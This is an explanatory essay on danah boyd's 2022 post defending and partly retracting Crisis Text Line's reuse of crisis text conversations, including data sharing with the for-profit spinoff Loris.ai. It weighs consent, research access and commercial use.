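# danah boyd on Crisis Text Line, Loris.ai and the reuse of crisis conversations for AI

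## How Crisis Text Line used its conversations before Loris.ai, 2013–2017

On 31 January 2022 the technology researcher danah boyd published a blog post, *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. Three days earlier Politico had reported that Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit that supports people in crisis by text message, had shared conversation records with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had spun off to sell customer service software. She sat on the nonprofit's board and had voted to create the company, and she wrote the post to explain that vote and the decisions about data that led to it.

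Crisis Text Line began in August 2013 in Chicago and El Paso. Its founder, Nancy Lublin, was at the time running DoSomething.org, a youth organization that ran volunteering campaigns by text message. Teenagers kept replying to those messages with their own troubles, and one girl wrote that her father was raping her. In a 2015 TED talk, *The Heartbreaking Text That Inspired a Crisis Help Line*, Lublin said the new service reached all 295 US area codes within four months, with no marketing. A person in crisis (a texter) texts 741741, receives a few automated messages and waits for a counselor, a volunteer with about 34 hours of training. Three quarters of the people writing in were under 25, according to Wollner (2017), *To: Anyone. Help Me*, a magazine profile of Lublin.

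boyd joined the founding board because of what she knew about young people and technology. She founded the research institute Data & Society and wrote *It's Complicated*, a book on the social lives of teenagers online. Much of her work concerns privacy, and she understood why this service would appeal to teenagers: when they are in crisis, she told The Wall Street Journal, "the need for privacy trumps all else". By the time of the post she had been a director for eight years, and had chaired the board from June 2020.

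### Why a text line keeps its conversations

According to boyd, Crisis Text Line's system stored messages from the start because a texter may go quiet and come back hours or days later, when a different counselor is on shift and needs to see what came before. The board then had to consider how long to keep the messages, whether the organization could secure them, and when to delete them.

The board decided that anyone could have their data deleted at any time by texting a codeword, which Wollner gives as LOOFAH. The terms of service, linked in the automated first messages, explained the procedure. boyd assumed that nobody in crisis would read them, so she cared more that counselors knew about the codeword and could give it to texters who asked. But texters who did not know that the organization kept their messages had little reason to ask how to delete them. The Living Library's *R U There?*,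 an extract from a 2015 New Yorker article, describes the automated messages. One welcomed the texter, and another linked to the privacy policy and explained that "STOP" would end the conversation.

Texters accepted the terms of service by continuing to text. boyd did not treat this as a substitute for informed consent, which is stricter because it requires a person to agree freely and understand what they are agreeing to. The difference matters most for secondary use, which is using data for a purpose other than helping the person who supplied it. Texters stood to benefit when a counselor used their location to suggest a nearby clinic, or when a supervisor read along to support the counselor. Decisions about using the data were harder when the benefit would go to other people.

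### Training, triage and trends

Crisis Text Line first used its conversations to train counselors. The original course drew on other helplines, academic literature and advice from people with a background in social work and psychology. Counselors were also learning on the job, and the board wondered whether past conversations could pass that experience on to newcomers. boyd saw that the terms of service allowed this, but thought that did not settle whether it was ethical. She concluded that using conversations for training without explicit consent was ethical, and that refusing to do so would have been unethical, because the organization existed to help people in crisis and better counselors would help them more. A later page on the organization's website, *Data Philosophy*, gives examples of the kind of lesson conversations could provide. Texters reported more satisfaction when counselors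 named their strengths, and the most effective words for doing so were "brave", "smart" and "proud".

Lublin also told the TED audience how combinations of words could indicate what a texter was dealing with. The service had by then exchanged 6.5 million messages, which she called "a really juicy corpus". If a texter used the words "numbs" and "sleeve", she said, there was "a 99 percent match for cutting". She gave the same figure for substance abuse when a texter used "mg" and "rubber band". Software then showed the counselor questions to try or the addresses of three drug clinics near the texter. Lublin did not explain how the organization had calculated the 99 percent, and such a figure does not show how many cases the rule misses. Her third example was "sex", "oral" and "Mormon", which she took to mean that the texter was wondering whether he or she was gay. Those three words were enough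 for a guess at someone's religion and sexuality, and they would stay in the record even if the texter's name were deleted.

Crisis Text Line used the same kind of analysis to decide who got help first. When texters outnumbered the available counselors, an algorithm scanned their opening messages, marked those that suggested a high risk of suicide as "code orange", and moved the people who sent them to the front of the queue. Some of the signals were unexpected. Lublin told Wollner that the names of common painkillers were sixteen times more likely than the word "suicide" to precede a call to 911. During one surge in demand, high-risk texters waited 42 seconds and low-risk texters around five minutes.

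boyd supported this ranking, known as triage, and says that she struggled with it for years. Answering people in order of arrival might look fair, but a person in the middle of a suicide attempt cannot wait. On the other hand, intake messages do not always predict who is in most danger, and the organization learned in retrospect that the signals could be biased. She concluded that it had a duty to keep improving the algorithm, which meant using one person's messages, without direct consent, to help another. Of all the secondary uses this one has perhaps the best claim to necessity, since the alternative was a queue that ignored risk altogether. The waiting times, though, show only that the algorithm was fast for the people it flagged. They say nothing about those it failed to flag.

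Software already helped with intake and training, and at one board meeting someone asked whether it should conduct some of the conversations too. "Absolutely not," boyd recalls answering. The board adopted her rule, "augmentation not automation". Lublin took the same position in public. Asked whether chatbots would one day replace counselors, she told Wollner that anyone who texts in deserves a reply from a human. The board's rule covered only who would talk to texters and did not limit what software could learn from the transcripts.

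Crisis Text Line also published patterns from its conversations. In February 2014 it released early findings, including that teenagers in El Paso sent three times as many texts about depression as those in Chicago, according to Pai's *Crisis Text Line opens up its mental health texting data set to researchers*. Later that year it launched a public website, CrisisTrends.org, with charts of issues by state, day and hour. Lublin wanted schools to know that eating disorders peaked on Mondays so that they could have guidance counselors on hand. boyd supported publication because other mental health organizations said the patterns helped them. The published data were totals that showed no individual conversations, so they carried much less risk for texters than the transcripts did. It was also easy to read too much into them. Lublin called Montana "the number one state for suicidal ideation", but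 her figures covered only people who had texted the service.

### The data enclave

Academics wanted the conversations themselves, and boyd was more reluctant about this. She had criticized some of Facebook's experiments on its users and had generally opposed research on the data people leave in private companies' systems. She writes that texters "were not consenting to be studied". But the organization lacked the resources to answer all its own questions about what helped people, and she felt "queasy" about keeping useful findings from other services. She decided to support research that could help texters and counselors, and became the board member who oversaw it.

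Some outside researchers had early access to the data. In August 2016 Stanford News (2016) reported on a study by Tim Althoff, Kevin Clark and Jure Leskovec of 660,000 messages from 15,000 counseling sessions. Crisis Text Line lists the study among the research based on its data. By then the organization was building a more formal arrangement, a data enclave in which approved academics could analyze the records but not take them away. Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues (2019) describe this 18-month pilot in detail in *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*. Several of them had helped to run or advise the pilot, and critics later disputed the paper's account of consent and commercial use.

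The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, paid for the pilot, which cost about $900,000. An advisory data ethics committee of 15 people from 13 institutions worked out the rules between January 2016 and April 2017. Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, chaired the committee, and the organization's executives approved its recommendations.

A research team had to pass through several stages:

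- Staff at Crisis Text Line reviewed the proposal for competence, feasibility and value, and the ethics committee then looked for problems with confidentiality, security and research ethics.
- The team's university had to approve the project through its institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it may begin.
- The lead researcher and the university both signed a data use agreement, which made the university answerable for the researcher's conduct.
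- The team received a custom dataset, with only the variables it needed, for up to a year. The data stayed on a remote machine with copying and exporting disabled.
- Crisis Text Line checked results and manuscripts for accidental breaches of confidentiality before the researchers submitted them to a journal.

Staff de-identified the datasets by removing names, addresses, email addresses and social media handles. If another detail seemed risky, such as the name of a texter's university, they altered it or made it vaguer. Pisani and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still work out whom a record describes, because very few facts are enough to single a person out and other datasets can fill in the gaps. boyd gives the same reason for the contracts and access limits, saying that scrubbing might fail, so researchers also had to promise not to try to re-identify anyone. Texters would therefore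 have had less protection if the same files had gone to a recipient not bound by those contracts and limits.

Consent was the weakest part of the arrangement. Before each conversation, texters received a link to the terms of service, which said that the organization might share information with researchers. Pisani and colleagues call this informing users "in an unobtrusive way". It notified only those who followed the link, which falls well short of informed consent. An IRB can sometimes waive consent for de-identified data, so the design was not unusual for research, but it left texters dependent on other people's judgment about what was acceptable.

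More than 100 teams applied and 20 were accepted, from 18 universities. One proposed to study whether living at high altitude raises the risk of depression and suicide. The first teams got their data only in January 2017, about nine months after approval, and many researchers had no funding and worked on weekends. Hosting and supporting each team separately cost more than Crisis Text Line had expected. *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024), by Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer counselor and a critic of the organization, cites emails in which Crisis Text Line told the ethics committee on 3 August 2017 that the enclave would close at the end of September. When Pisani and colleagues wrote their paper, no enclave team had published its analysis.

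In place of the enclave, Crisis Text Line worked with a few trusted partners and invited research fellows to study the data at its New York office. *Finding Your Voice* (Zhang, Filbin and colleagues, 2019), which came out of the fellowship, followed 3,475 counselors through their first 120 conversations to see whether experience changed the way they wrote. To measure how much counselors varied their language from one texter to the next, the researchers built a simple model of each counselor's word frequencies and tested how poorly it predicted that counselor's other conversations. To measure how far counselors differed from their peers, they tested how poorly a colleague's model predicted the counselor's conversations. Between the first 20 conversations and the last 20, variation rose for 58 percent of counselors and difference from peers rose for 73 percent. Experienced counselors used less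 of the wording in the training material and more casual words such as "hey" and "gotcha".

It is less clear whether this made them better at the work. Texters rated only about a quarter of all conversations. They found 89 percent of the rated conversations with the most varied third of experienced counselors helpful, compared with 86 percent for the least varied third. Still, the organization could hardly have learned any of this from totals on a public website.

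Reierson cites this study as an enclave paper that names "customer service" and "business interactions" as possible extensions. Both phrases appear in the paper, where Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could also help explain conversations in fields such as academic advising and customer service, where people have to learn to hold good conversations. But they obtained their data through the later fellowship, with conversations running to September 2018, and they propose reusing the method, not giving crisis transcripts to a business. The passage shows that researchers saw a similarity between counseling and customer service by 2019, but it is poor evidence of what anyone planned while the enclave was open.

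### The promise of no commercial use

Under the enclave's rules, academics could not run projects that served for-profit ventures or plan to make money from the results. In February 2016, Crisis Text Line made a broader promise about its own conduct on the frequently asked questions (FAQ) page that accompanied the call for applications. It said it would "NEVER" share data for commercial use. It answered a question about whether it was selling the data with "Nope. Heck no." and then "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Reierson quotes the page from an archived copy, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, quoted the same closing words in 2022.

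Some later accounts overstate the promise. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* quotes the organization as saying it "will NEVER share data", but omits the words about commercial use. A blanket promise would have made no sense on a page that invited researchers to apply for data. The actual wording is still damaging because it specifically names the kind of use that later caused the scandal. It also went further than the rule boyd remembers from the boardroom, "No selling of data, period", which, read narrowly, allows commercial use without a sale.

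By 29 July 2017, the address of the research application page led to a general statement of the organization's data philosophy, which Reierson found contained none of the earlier language against commercial use. Applications had closed and the end of the enclave would be announced within days, so the FAQ may have disappeared because the program it described was ending. That would explain the missing page, but not why the organization didn't repeat its promise about texters' data, which had no natural expiry date. boyd does not mention the FAQ in her post. Loris.ai came into existence less than four months after the FAQ was removed.

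## The Loris.ai agreement and its disclosure, 2017–January 2022

The idea for Loris.ai came from the counselors' training. Volunteers kept telling the board that the training helped them at work and at home, and companies were asking Crisis Text Line to teach their employees to handle difficult conversations. boyd recalls that the directors saw such training as part of the mission but could not afford to offer it to everyone who wanted it. Corporate human resources departments could pay, and Lublin proposed to the board a plan to earn money from them.

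### The money problem and the vote

boyd describes a board worried about how long philanthropy would last. Foundations had paid to start the service, but their program officers wanted it to find other sources of money. Large technology companies relied on the text line to help their users in crisis and often paid little or nothing for it.

Crisis Text Line recorded $2.6 million in new contributions in 2017 and spent $10.8 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2020). Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* (2022) gives the $2.6 million as the whole of that year's income, but fees, investments and donated services brought the total to $4.6 million. The organization was also still drawing on large gifts from earlier years, and it finished 2017 with net assets of $20.8 million, nearly two years' spending. It was not about to close, but it depended heavily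 on a few donors. In 2018, when contributions jumped to $25 million, three donors supplied 68 percent of all income.

The board considered several ways to earn money. Crisis Text Line could have billed insurance companies, but many texters had no insurance, and boyd thought the insurers' real interest was the data. Other groups wanted to buy the data, but the board refused. The organization already charged for some services, including, according to its accounts, a "premium data dashboard" for filtering and analyzing statistics. The directors also discussed setting up an in-house paid training unit but feared it would distract staff from the crisis service. They eventually allowed Lublin to start a separate company, in which the nonprofit would keep a large stake and the right to a board seat.

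According to boyd, some directors saw the company as a way to reduce financial risk, because the nonprofit could collect dividends or sell its stake if the business did well. She voted for it because she thought fewer people might need a crisis line if someone else could teach many more people the skills that counselors learn. She argued against some of the proposals, found the decision hard, and now says she would vote the other way. Crisis Text Line's undated list of directors, *Board & Advisors*, includes Lublin, but boyd does not report who took part in the vote or how close it was.

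The financial argument applied to any profitable product, but her reason for voting yes depended on Loris.ai teaching people something they would use in the rest of their lives.

### The terms

Loris.ai became a company on 16 November 2017, according to public records that Reierson cites. Crisis Text Line acquired its shares in January 2018 and licensed its materials to the company on 10 January. Axios' *Scoop* (2018) made the news public on 6 February.

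The license was non-exclusive, and Loris.ai could not transfer it or license the materials to anyone else. The company would pay 1 percent of its net annual revenue above $2 million. It would have owed $80,000 on net revenue of $10 million, and would have needed $102 million to owe $1 million. The fee would probably have contributed little to a nonprofit that spent more than $10 million a year, so any large financial return had to come from the shares.

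Crisis Text Line held 5.3 million of the 10 million common shares that Loris.ai could issue, which explains the 53 percent stake reported in its 2017 accounts. "We literally own it," the organization wrote in *What is Loris.ai?*, an early post on its website. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements with Supplementary Information* (2020), which cover 2019, report that the stake no longer exceeded 50 percent and gave the nonprofit "significant influence, but not control". They do not explain the drop. They value the holding at $53, which is the face value of 5.3 million shares at a thousandth of a cent each and does not indicate what a buyer would have paid.

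At first Lublin was chief executive of both organizations. Satre Meloy, in *Nancy Lublin is Saving Lives with Big Data*, reports that she gave all of the founders' equity in Loris.ai to Crisis Text Line. This is hard to reconcile with Crisis Text Line's *Consolidated Financial Statements with Supplementary Information* (2020), which cover 2018 and list 700,000 voting shares belonging to the nonprofit's chief executive, about 8 percent of all the shares issued by the end of that year. By those figures, the head of the organization that supplied the data had a personal stake in the company that received it. Reierson objects that Lublin was making deals with herself. The board's approval partly answers this objection, since the directors rejected any plan that would have given Loris.ai full access to the nonprofit's systems.

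According to boyd, Loris.ai got controlled access to scrubbed data "solely to build models for training", under an agreement that paralleled the one for academic researchers. Both arrangements removed personal details and restricted access, but the research enclave had barred projects that served for-profit ventures such as Loris.ai. The company's license also let it modify Crisis Text Line's "materials" and create derivative works from them for its own business. The accounts do not define "materials", and neither they nor boyd describes any outside review comparable to an IRB's.

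In *What is Loris.ai?*, Crisis Text Line explained its majority stake in the company, the shared chief executive and the plan to build on its "data-informed training", but did not mention that Loris.ai would receive conversation records. Loris.ai said more about the data on its early website, where it promised software based on both the counselor training and a "large sentiment-rich data corpus".

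### From training videos to customer service software

Loris.ai began by making training videos for businesses. Lublin told reporters that people who learned to have hard conversations would help women, people of color and other marginalized people get "a seat at the table". In a second article, in February 2022, Mashable cited a person who had met Lublin about a job in March 2018 and said Lublin was already considering customer service software. A former employee said the company changed direction in late 2018. Loris.ai told Mashable that it needed to grow and that software could improve far more conversations than training courses could.

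In 2019, the year Etie Hertz joined as chief executive, the company started work on an extension for the Chrome browser that read customer service tickets, analyzed their emotional tone and suggested replies. The product it later sold did much the same thing. Loris.ai's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Loris.ai blog post and Mashable's description together show how it worked:

1. A business installed Loris.ai as an app inside the system its agents already used, such as Zendesk or Salesforce.
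2. As a customer's messages came in, the software scored them for what the customer wanted and how the customer seemed to feel.
3. The software suggested wording while the conversation was still going on, and the agent replied.
4. A web dashboard displayed the results.

Loris.ai did not offer bots, which it considered unsuited to complex situations. In that respect it followed boyd's rule for the crisis line that software should assist people, not replace them.

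It is much harder to establish what the crisis conversations contributed. Loris.ai advertised that it had learned from "the largest mental health data set in history", and it removed the Crisis Text Line connection from its marketing only in February 2022. Yet the company told Mashable that it had developed the software using counselors' techniques and choice of words, not texters' language. The former employee could not remember any case in which something learned from the crisis data had helped the product. They called the crisis data and Loris.ai's work "two different universes", and recalled a colleague's frustration at being asked to use data that was not useful.

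If that is right, the data was more useful to Loris.ai as advertising than as training material. By then the company had good reason to play down its use of the transcripts, but the former employee, who criticized Loris.ai in other ways, had no obvious reason to help it. Even so, the denial covers less than it seems to. The transcripts also include counselors' words, and people can learn little from a counselor's reply without reading the message it answers. The former employee's account also implies that Loris.ai staff worked with the conversations, whether or not anything useful came of it.

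boyd's post does not mention the change of product. She describes training tools for people who would never volunteer on the crisis line, and the videos fit that description. An employee who takes a course on difficult conversations can use the skill with a colleague or a teenage son. Software that proposes the next sentence can improve a conversation without the agent learning anything. Loris.ai told Mashable that this was "the same concept of empathetic conversational training" in a different medium, and an agent who reads good suggestions all day may well pick something up. But the company promised its clients higher customer satisfaction, lower staff turnover and less time spent on each case. None of those measures whether agents became better at helping people, which was the benefit boyd had voted for.

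The directors could have noticed Loris.ai's purpose in the 2018 accounts, which the auditors addressed to the board in July 2019. The accounts describe that purpose as developing "real-time training software for customer service agents".

### New leadership, three audits and a freeze

In June 2020 employees of Crisis Text Line came to the board with "grave concerns" about the organization. According to The Verge's *Crisis Mode*, staff had tried to tell the directors about a pattern of racial insensitivity and went to Twitter when that did not work. Lublin lost her job as chief executive, and boyd took over as board chair. Loris.ai then asked Lublin to leave its board too. The nonprofit could have named a replacement but chose not to, so it had a large stake in the company but no representative on its board.

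Some employees doubted that the organization's data practices were as strong as the board believed, though data was not their main complaint. The board responded with three audits, which boyd oversaw. One revisited an earlier review of privacy and security in more depth. Independent teams conducted the other two, on data governance and on the ethical use of data and bias in it. boyd says the auditors consulted counselors, staff and partner organizations and gave useful feedback, but she does not report their findings or whether they looked at Loris.ai.

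She deliberately put off any change to the Loris.ai contract so that the board could deal with employees' concerns and find a permanent chief executive. The board froze the agreement and committed to reviewing it in 2022. Those priorities were reasonable for an organization in turmoil, and the freeze prevented new transfers, but the license remained in place and the company kept the earlier data. The nonprofit no longer had much financial reason to keep the deal. It ended 2020 with $40 million in cash, up from $8.5 million a year earlier, according to its accounts for that year (Crisis Text Line, 2022).

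It is unclear from boyd's post how much of this period she spent as chair. She dates her term from June 2020 to "the beginning of January 2021", about seven months. But she also writes about the changes of "the last 18 months" and, in the same passage, about what she chose to do "as the board chair". Eighteen months from June 2020 runs to the end of 2021, so she may have meant January 2022. She may equally have stepped down after seven months and been describing work that the board continued without her. How much responsibility she had when a volunteer challenged the agreement in August 2021 depends partly on which reading is correct.

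### A volunteer objects

That volunteer, Timothy Reierson, thought that people in crisis could not give informed consent to commercial use of what they wrote, and he raised this inside the organization. He says managers warned him to stop or lose his place. He wrote an opinion paper, dated 21 August, and tried to post it in a discussion space for volunteers and staff. He says the organization revoked his login within hours.

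Two days after the date on the paper, boyd emailed Reierson in reply to an open letter. By his summary, boyd told him that the organization had already considered the issue and that his actions could cause harm. He answered at length the next day and says nobody wrote back. On 8 September he started a petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics*, which called on the organization to phase out making money from crisis conversations, let volunteers and staff discuss the matter safely, and adopt a public code of data ethics.

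Crisis Text Line gave a different reason for dismissing Reierson. Audacy's *Former Crisis Text Line employee discusses controversy* quotes its general counsel as saying that he "violated Code of Conduct". Reierson denied this and said he was dismissed for sharing the paper. The organization may have regarded posting the paper as the violation, but the counsel's quoted statement does not specify the conduct. Some reports, including Audacy's headline, call Reierson a former employee, but he was a volunteer, as The Verge acknowledged in a correction.

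### Politico's report and the end of the agreement

Reierson's campaign reached a far larger audience on 28 January 2022, when Politico published an investigation by Alexandra Levine, *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions*. Since 2013, Crisis Text Line had exchanged 219 million messages in 6.7 million conversations, but these totals do not show how many conversations Loris.ai received. Levine also reported that over four years Loris.ai had paid the nonprofit about $21,000, for office space, and had not yet owed it a share of revenue. If the original formula still applied, then the company's net revenue had never exceeded $2 million in a year.

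Loris.ai may have paid more than the $21,000. Crisis Text Line's accounts list $25,043 in income from the company in 2018 alone, with no stated purpose, and a separate agreement covered management and administrative services. Both sums are tiny compared with the nonprofit's budget.

Crisis Text Line and boyd both said that the sharing had stopped long before the article appeared, but they gave different dates. boyd wrote that the organization had shared no data since the change in leadership, which puts the end no later than mid-2020. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* said that Loris.ai had not accessed any data "since the beginning of 2020". *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025), a journal reply by the organization's later chief executive, also put the last access in early 2020.

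These statements can all be true if Loris.ai stopped looking at the data some months before Lublin left and the board then made sure it did not start again. In that case, the freeze interrupted nothing, and the company had already lost interest, as the former employee's account suggests. But all three statements come from the nonprofit's side, and none cites access records.

On 31 January 2022, three days after Politico's article, Crisis Text Line ended the data-sharing relationship and removed it from its terms of service. It also asked Loris.ai to delete the data it had received. Trujillo later wrote, in firmer terms, that the nonprofit had cut all ties with the company that year and "required the return or deletion" of the data. Neither statement confirms that Loris.ai deleted any data or mentions models or software it might already have built with the conversations.

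## What boyd's post argues about consent, 31 January 2022

boyd published her post on the day Crisis Text Line ended its data-sharing agreement with Loris.ai. She was still a director, but she stressed that the post gave her personal view and not that of the board or the organization. Other people who worked on technology ethics were calling for the affair to become a case study, and she gave this as her reason for going into so much detail. She added that she would have been outraged too if she had known only what the public knew.

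Six weeks later, Raicu summarized the post in *Crisis Data*, a teaching case from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, and asked students to answer some of boyd's questions.

### What she retracts and what she defends

Most of the criticism that weekend was about Loris.ai's access to crisis conversations. boyd wanted readers to see the decision to grant that access as one of a series, because the board had been using texters' data to help other people for years before Loris.ai existed. She had voted for the internal uses, the research program and Loris.ai. She accepts responsibility for all three votes but takes back only her vote for Loris.ai.

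On Loris.ai, boyd reports the board's conclusion that sharing the data was wrong and says that, knowing what she knows now, she would not have voted for the company. She does not say what she has learned. She may mean that the company moved from training people to selling customer service software, in which case the original plan may have been sound but poorly executed. Or she may mean that the plan was wrong from the start because crisis conversations should never have gone to a business. The post fits both readings, which lead to different rules for the next organization in the same position.

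She also admits that Crisis Text Line did not explain well enough what it did with data and why, and that she concentrated on problems inside the organization when she should have been grappling with the Loris.ai arrangement. An organization could correct both failures, one of openness and one of priority, and still share the data.

In the post, boyd still defends using conversations to train counselors, decide whom to answer first and support academic research. She concedes that texters do not come to the service to help the next person, but says that their conversations in effect do, and she considers that ethical.

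### Her four considerations

boyd lists four considerations that guided her votes. The first is consent. She believes in informed consent as an ideal and has followed it in her own research, but the organization's clinical staff taught her that insisting on it can sometimes get in the way of acting ethically. Her example is the decision to send emergency services to a texter who is in imminent danger, or who is about to endanger someone else, and has not agreed to it.

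Her second consideration is the balance between present and future people. She wants each conversation to help the next person who texts, and to help create a world in which fewer people need to. The third is a duty to the wider mental health field, since Crisis Text Line cannot serve everyone or be anyone's main source of care. The fourth is improvement over time. Counselors get better by studying what worked in their own and others' conversations, which helps texters.

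Three of these are reasons to use the data more, and most of what she writes about consent concerns its limits. boyd acknowledges a tension between the individual and the collective, and says that the duty to the field has to be balanced against respect for people in their darkest moments. But she doesn't say how much that respect should count or what would decide between the two.

boyd says the needs of texters and of the organization's own team come first, and she turns to money and law only after thinking through the ethics. That priority would settle a conflict between texters and investors. It helps less with secondary use, because the person who wrote the messages and the person those messages might help next year are both texters.

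### The argument in steps

boyd does not set out a formal argument. The following reconstruction, which is not hers, puts her reasoning in order:

1. People who accept the terms of service by continuing to text have not given informed consent.
2. Informed consent is an ideal that other duties can outweigh, as they do when a supervisor sends emergency services without it.
3. Crisis Text Line has duties to future texters and to other mental health services as well as to the person texting now.
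4. One texter's data can help it fulfill those duties.
5. Crisis Text Line may therefore use some data to help others without explicit consent, and sometimes it must.

She reaches the "must" in the case of counselor training.

In the first step, boyd concedes that "A ToS is not consent," which is a larger concession than it may appear. The terms ran to 50 pages, according to Raicu. Others who work with crisis conversations have been less strict. Crisis Text Line's later chief executive, Trujillo, wrote in 2025 that texters "must consent to the policy" to use the service. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020), a study of more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations, says the researchers had access "with the consent of the participants". If that means the terms of service, boyd would not accept the description. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier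 for Suicidality Prediction*, which used chats from the helpline krisenchat, states outright that its researchers obtained informed consent through the helpline's terms of service.

boyd's position is more honest, and it is also harder to defend. Having given up the claim that texters agreed, she has to justify each use by its benefits. She does not hold to this consistently, because one of her closing questions refers to the "implicit consent of users in crisis". Her phrase "paying it forward" has a similar problem. It normally describes a person who chooses to pass on a kindness, but here the organization made the choice on the texter's behalf.

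### How far the emergency example reaches

The second step depends on the emergency example. Crisis Text Line (2020) explained how such interventions work in a guide to what it calls active rescues. Counselors ask whether a texter has thoughts of suicide, a plan, the means to carry it out and a timeframe of 24 to 48 hours. If so, they try to agree with the texter on a plan for staying safe, which can be as simple as putting the means in another room. If that fails, a supervisor can contact a local 911 center while the counselor keeps texting. The organization said this happened in 0.82 percent of conversations, about 28 times a day, although another calculation in the guide implies about half that percentage.

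A supervisor may call 911 against a texter's wishes, so consent is not absolute. Anyone who accepts this practice needs a reason to object to secondary use beyond the texter's lack of consent.

But the circumstances that justify the call are mostly absent from secondary use. The supervisor usually overrides a person's wishes to save that same person's life, there is no time to wait, and someone judges each case individually. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* similarly says that a duty to rescue arises when someone faces serious harm that only the immediate action of others can prevent. That describes a texter on the point of suicide, but not the reuse of a conversation that has been stored for a year, which might benefit people who are mostly strangers to the person who wrote it.

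boyd's example also covers texters who threaten someone else. That is closer to secondary use, because the benefit goes to another person. Yet in that case the texter is the source of the danger, whereas someone who wrote about depression last year poses no threat to the people who text this year.

The example is also contested. Trans Lifeline's *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers*, a campaign page, argues that sending responders without consent increases suicidality, damages trust in hotlines and especially harms groups such as trans people and people of color. boyd also supports efforts to rely less on emergency services. An intervention that its defenders are trying to reduce is a weak justification for a routine practice that affects almost everyone who texts.

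US law offers a closer parallel in its rules for medical research on patients who are too ill to consent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* says an IRB may approve a clinical trial without consent if the patients' lives are in danger and the trial could benefit them directly. The researchers must consult the affected communities and publish their plans beforehand. They must also tell patients or their families as soon as feasible, and let them withdraw. The rule did not apply to Crisis Text Line, which was not running clinical trials. But it requires that research done without consent could benefit the patients themselves and be disclosed to the public, and boyd's argument requires neither.

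Crisis Text Line could also have asked for consent to other uses of the data after the emergency had passed, in the optional survey it already sent texters when a conversation ended. This would not have delayed anyone's help. But the organization would have lost a lot of data, because most texters do not complete the survey, and those who do may differ from those who don't. That is a serious drawback for triage, because an algorithm meant to recognize people at the highest risk has to be trained on their conversations, and they may be the least likely to reply. A company developing workplace training would have had much less need for every transcript.

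### Helping strangers at small cost

Even if emergencies do not justify secondary use, a duty to help others might. In *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) defend a position close to boyd's. They start from the duty of easy rescue, under which a person who can greatly help someone else with little sacrifice ought to do so. They extend this duty to groups, arguing that if each patient runs only a tiny risk by contributing a health record and the research brings large benefits, each ought to contribute and researchers need not ask first.

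Their conditions are stricter than hers. The research must be likely to have significant value for health and must pose minimal risk. Otherwise researchers should normally seek consent. They warn that a breach is more likely to cause harm when the subject is mental health, and they cite suicide attempts as an example of data that may be too risky to use without further protection. One remedy they suggest is a secure facility from which researchers cannot remove anything. Crisis Text Line's data enclave closely resembles such a facility.

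*In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) rejects the comparison with rescue. Pulling a drowning child out of a pond saves that child, while a research project may find nothing, or produce a treatment that never reaches patients. Ploug also argues that counting data breaches understates the harm. In studies he cites, between 12 and 15 percent of patients had withheld information from health care staff because of privacy concerns, and removing names does not end such concerns.

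Losing people's trust is especially serious for a crisis line. A teenager who suspects that strangers will study her messages may leave out the most important part, or never text at all. boyd wanted researchers to learn from the conversations "without ever, in any way, adding to someone's crisis", yet she doesn't include the harm of lost trust in any of her four considerations.

### Four uses compared

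boyd does not compare the uses of texters' data side by side. The table below does so as a test of her argument, and its last column is a judgment about what texters could reasonably have expected, not a survey result.

| Use | Who benefits | Who gets access | What a texter could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselor training | Later texters and the counselors themselves | Staff and counselors | That the service learns from experience, though perhaps not from their own messages |
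| Triage | Texters at high risk, while others may wait longer | Staff and the organization's software | That urgent cases come first, but not that old conversations help to identify them |
| Academic research | Later texters, other services and the researchers | Approved outsiders under contract | Very little, unless they had opened the terms of service |
| Loris.ai | The company and its clients, possibly the nonprofit, and perhaps people who would otherwise need a crisis line | A for-profit company under contract | Almost nothing, and the public promise of 2016 pointed the other way |

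Her argument is strongest for training and triage. The data stays with an organization the texter chose to contact, and the people these uses are meant to help are in the same position as the texter, who may well come back and benefit too. The argument still depends on evidence that the uses help, and boyd acknowledges that she has little. She does not know the best way to measure the quality of a conversation, and the organization often cannot find out whether a suicidal texter survived the night.

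Academic research sends the data further away, but it does not depend on the board's judgment alone. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces the federal test that an IRB had to apply at the time before waiving consent. The research had to involve no more than minimal risk, not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers also had to give subjects further information afterward where appropriate. Researchers can also strictly limit access to the data. For *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of how Crisis Text Line's counselors develop, the researchers kept the redacted conversations on internal servers that only they could use and never gave them to an outside language model.

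Loris.ai passes boyd's test more easily than it should. She voted for it because she was persuaded that it would reduce the need for a crisis line. That benefit satisfies her concern for future people and arguably her duty to the field. If such a benefit can justify going without consent, nothing in the five steps rules out the deal.

One of her conditions was that the training built on the data would "improve mental health more broadly". This would not have blocked the original plan, but it would have stopped what came later, because software that helps agents answer customer complaints is hard to fit into that description. The board could have ended the agreement on this ground when the company changed its product.

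A requirement that the use of transcripts be necessary might have done so. Crisis Text Line had created its first counselor course without any transcripts of its own. Loris.ai could have built a course for office workers in the same way, with help from experienced counselors. The transcripts might have improved it, but the board would have had to ask whether the improvement was worth giving a company access to people's accounts of abuse and suicidal thoughts.

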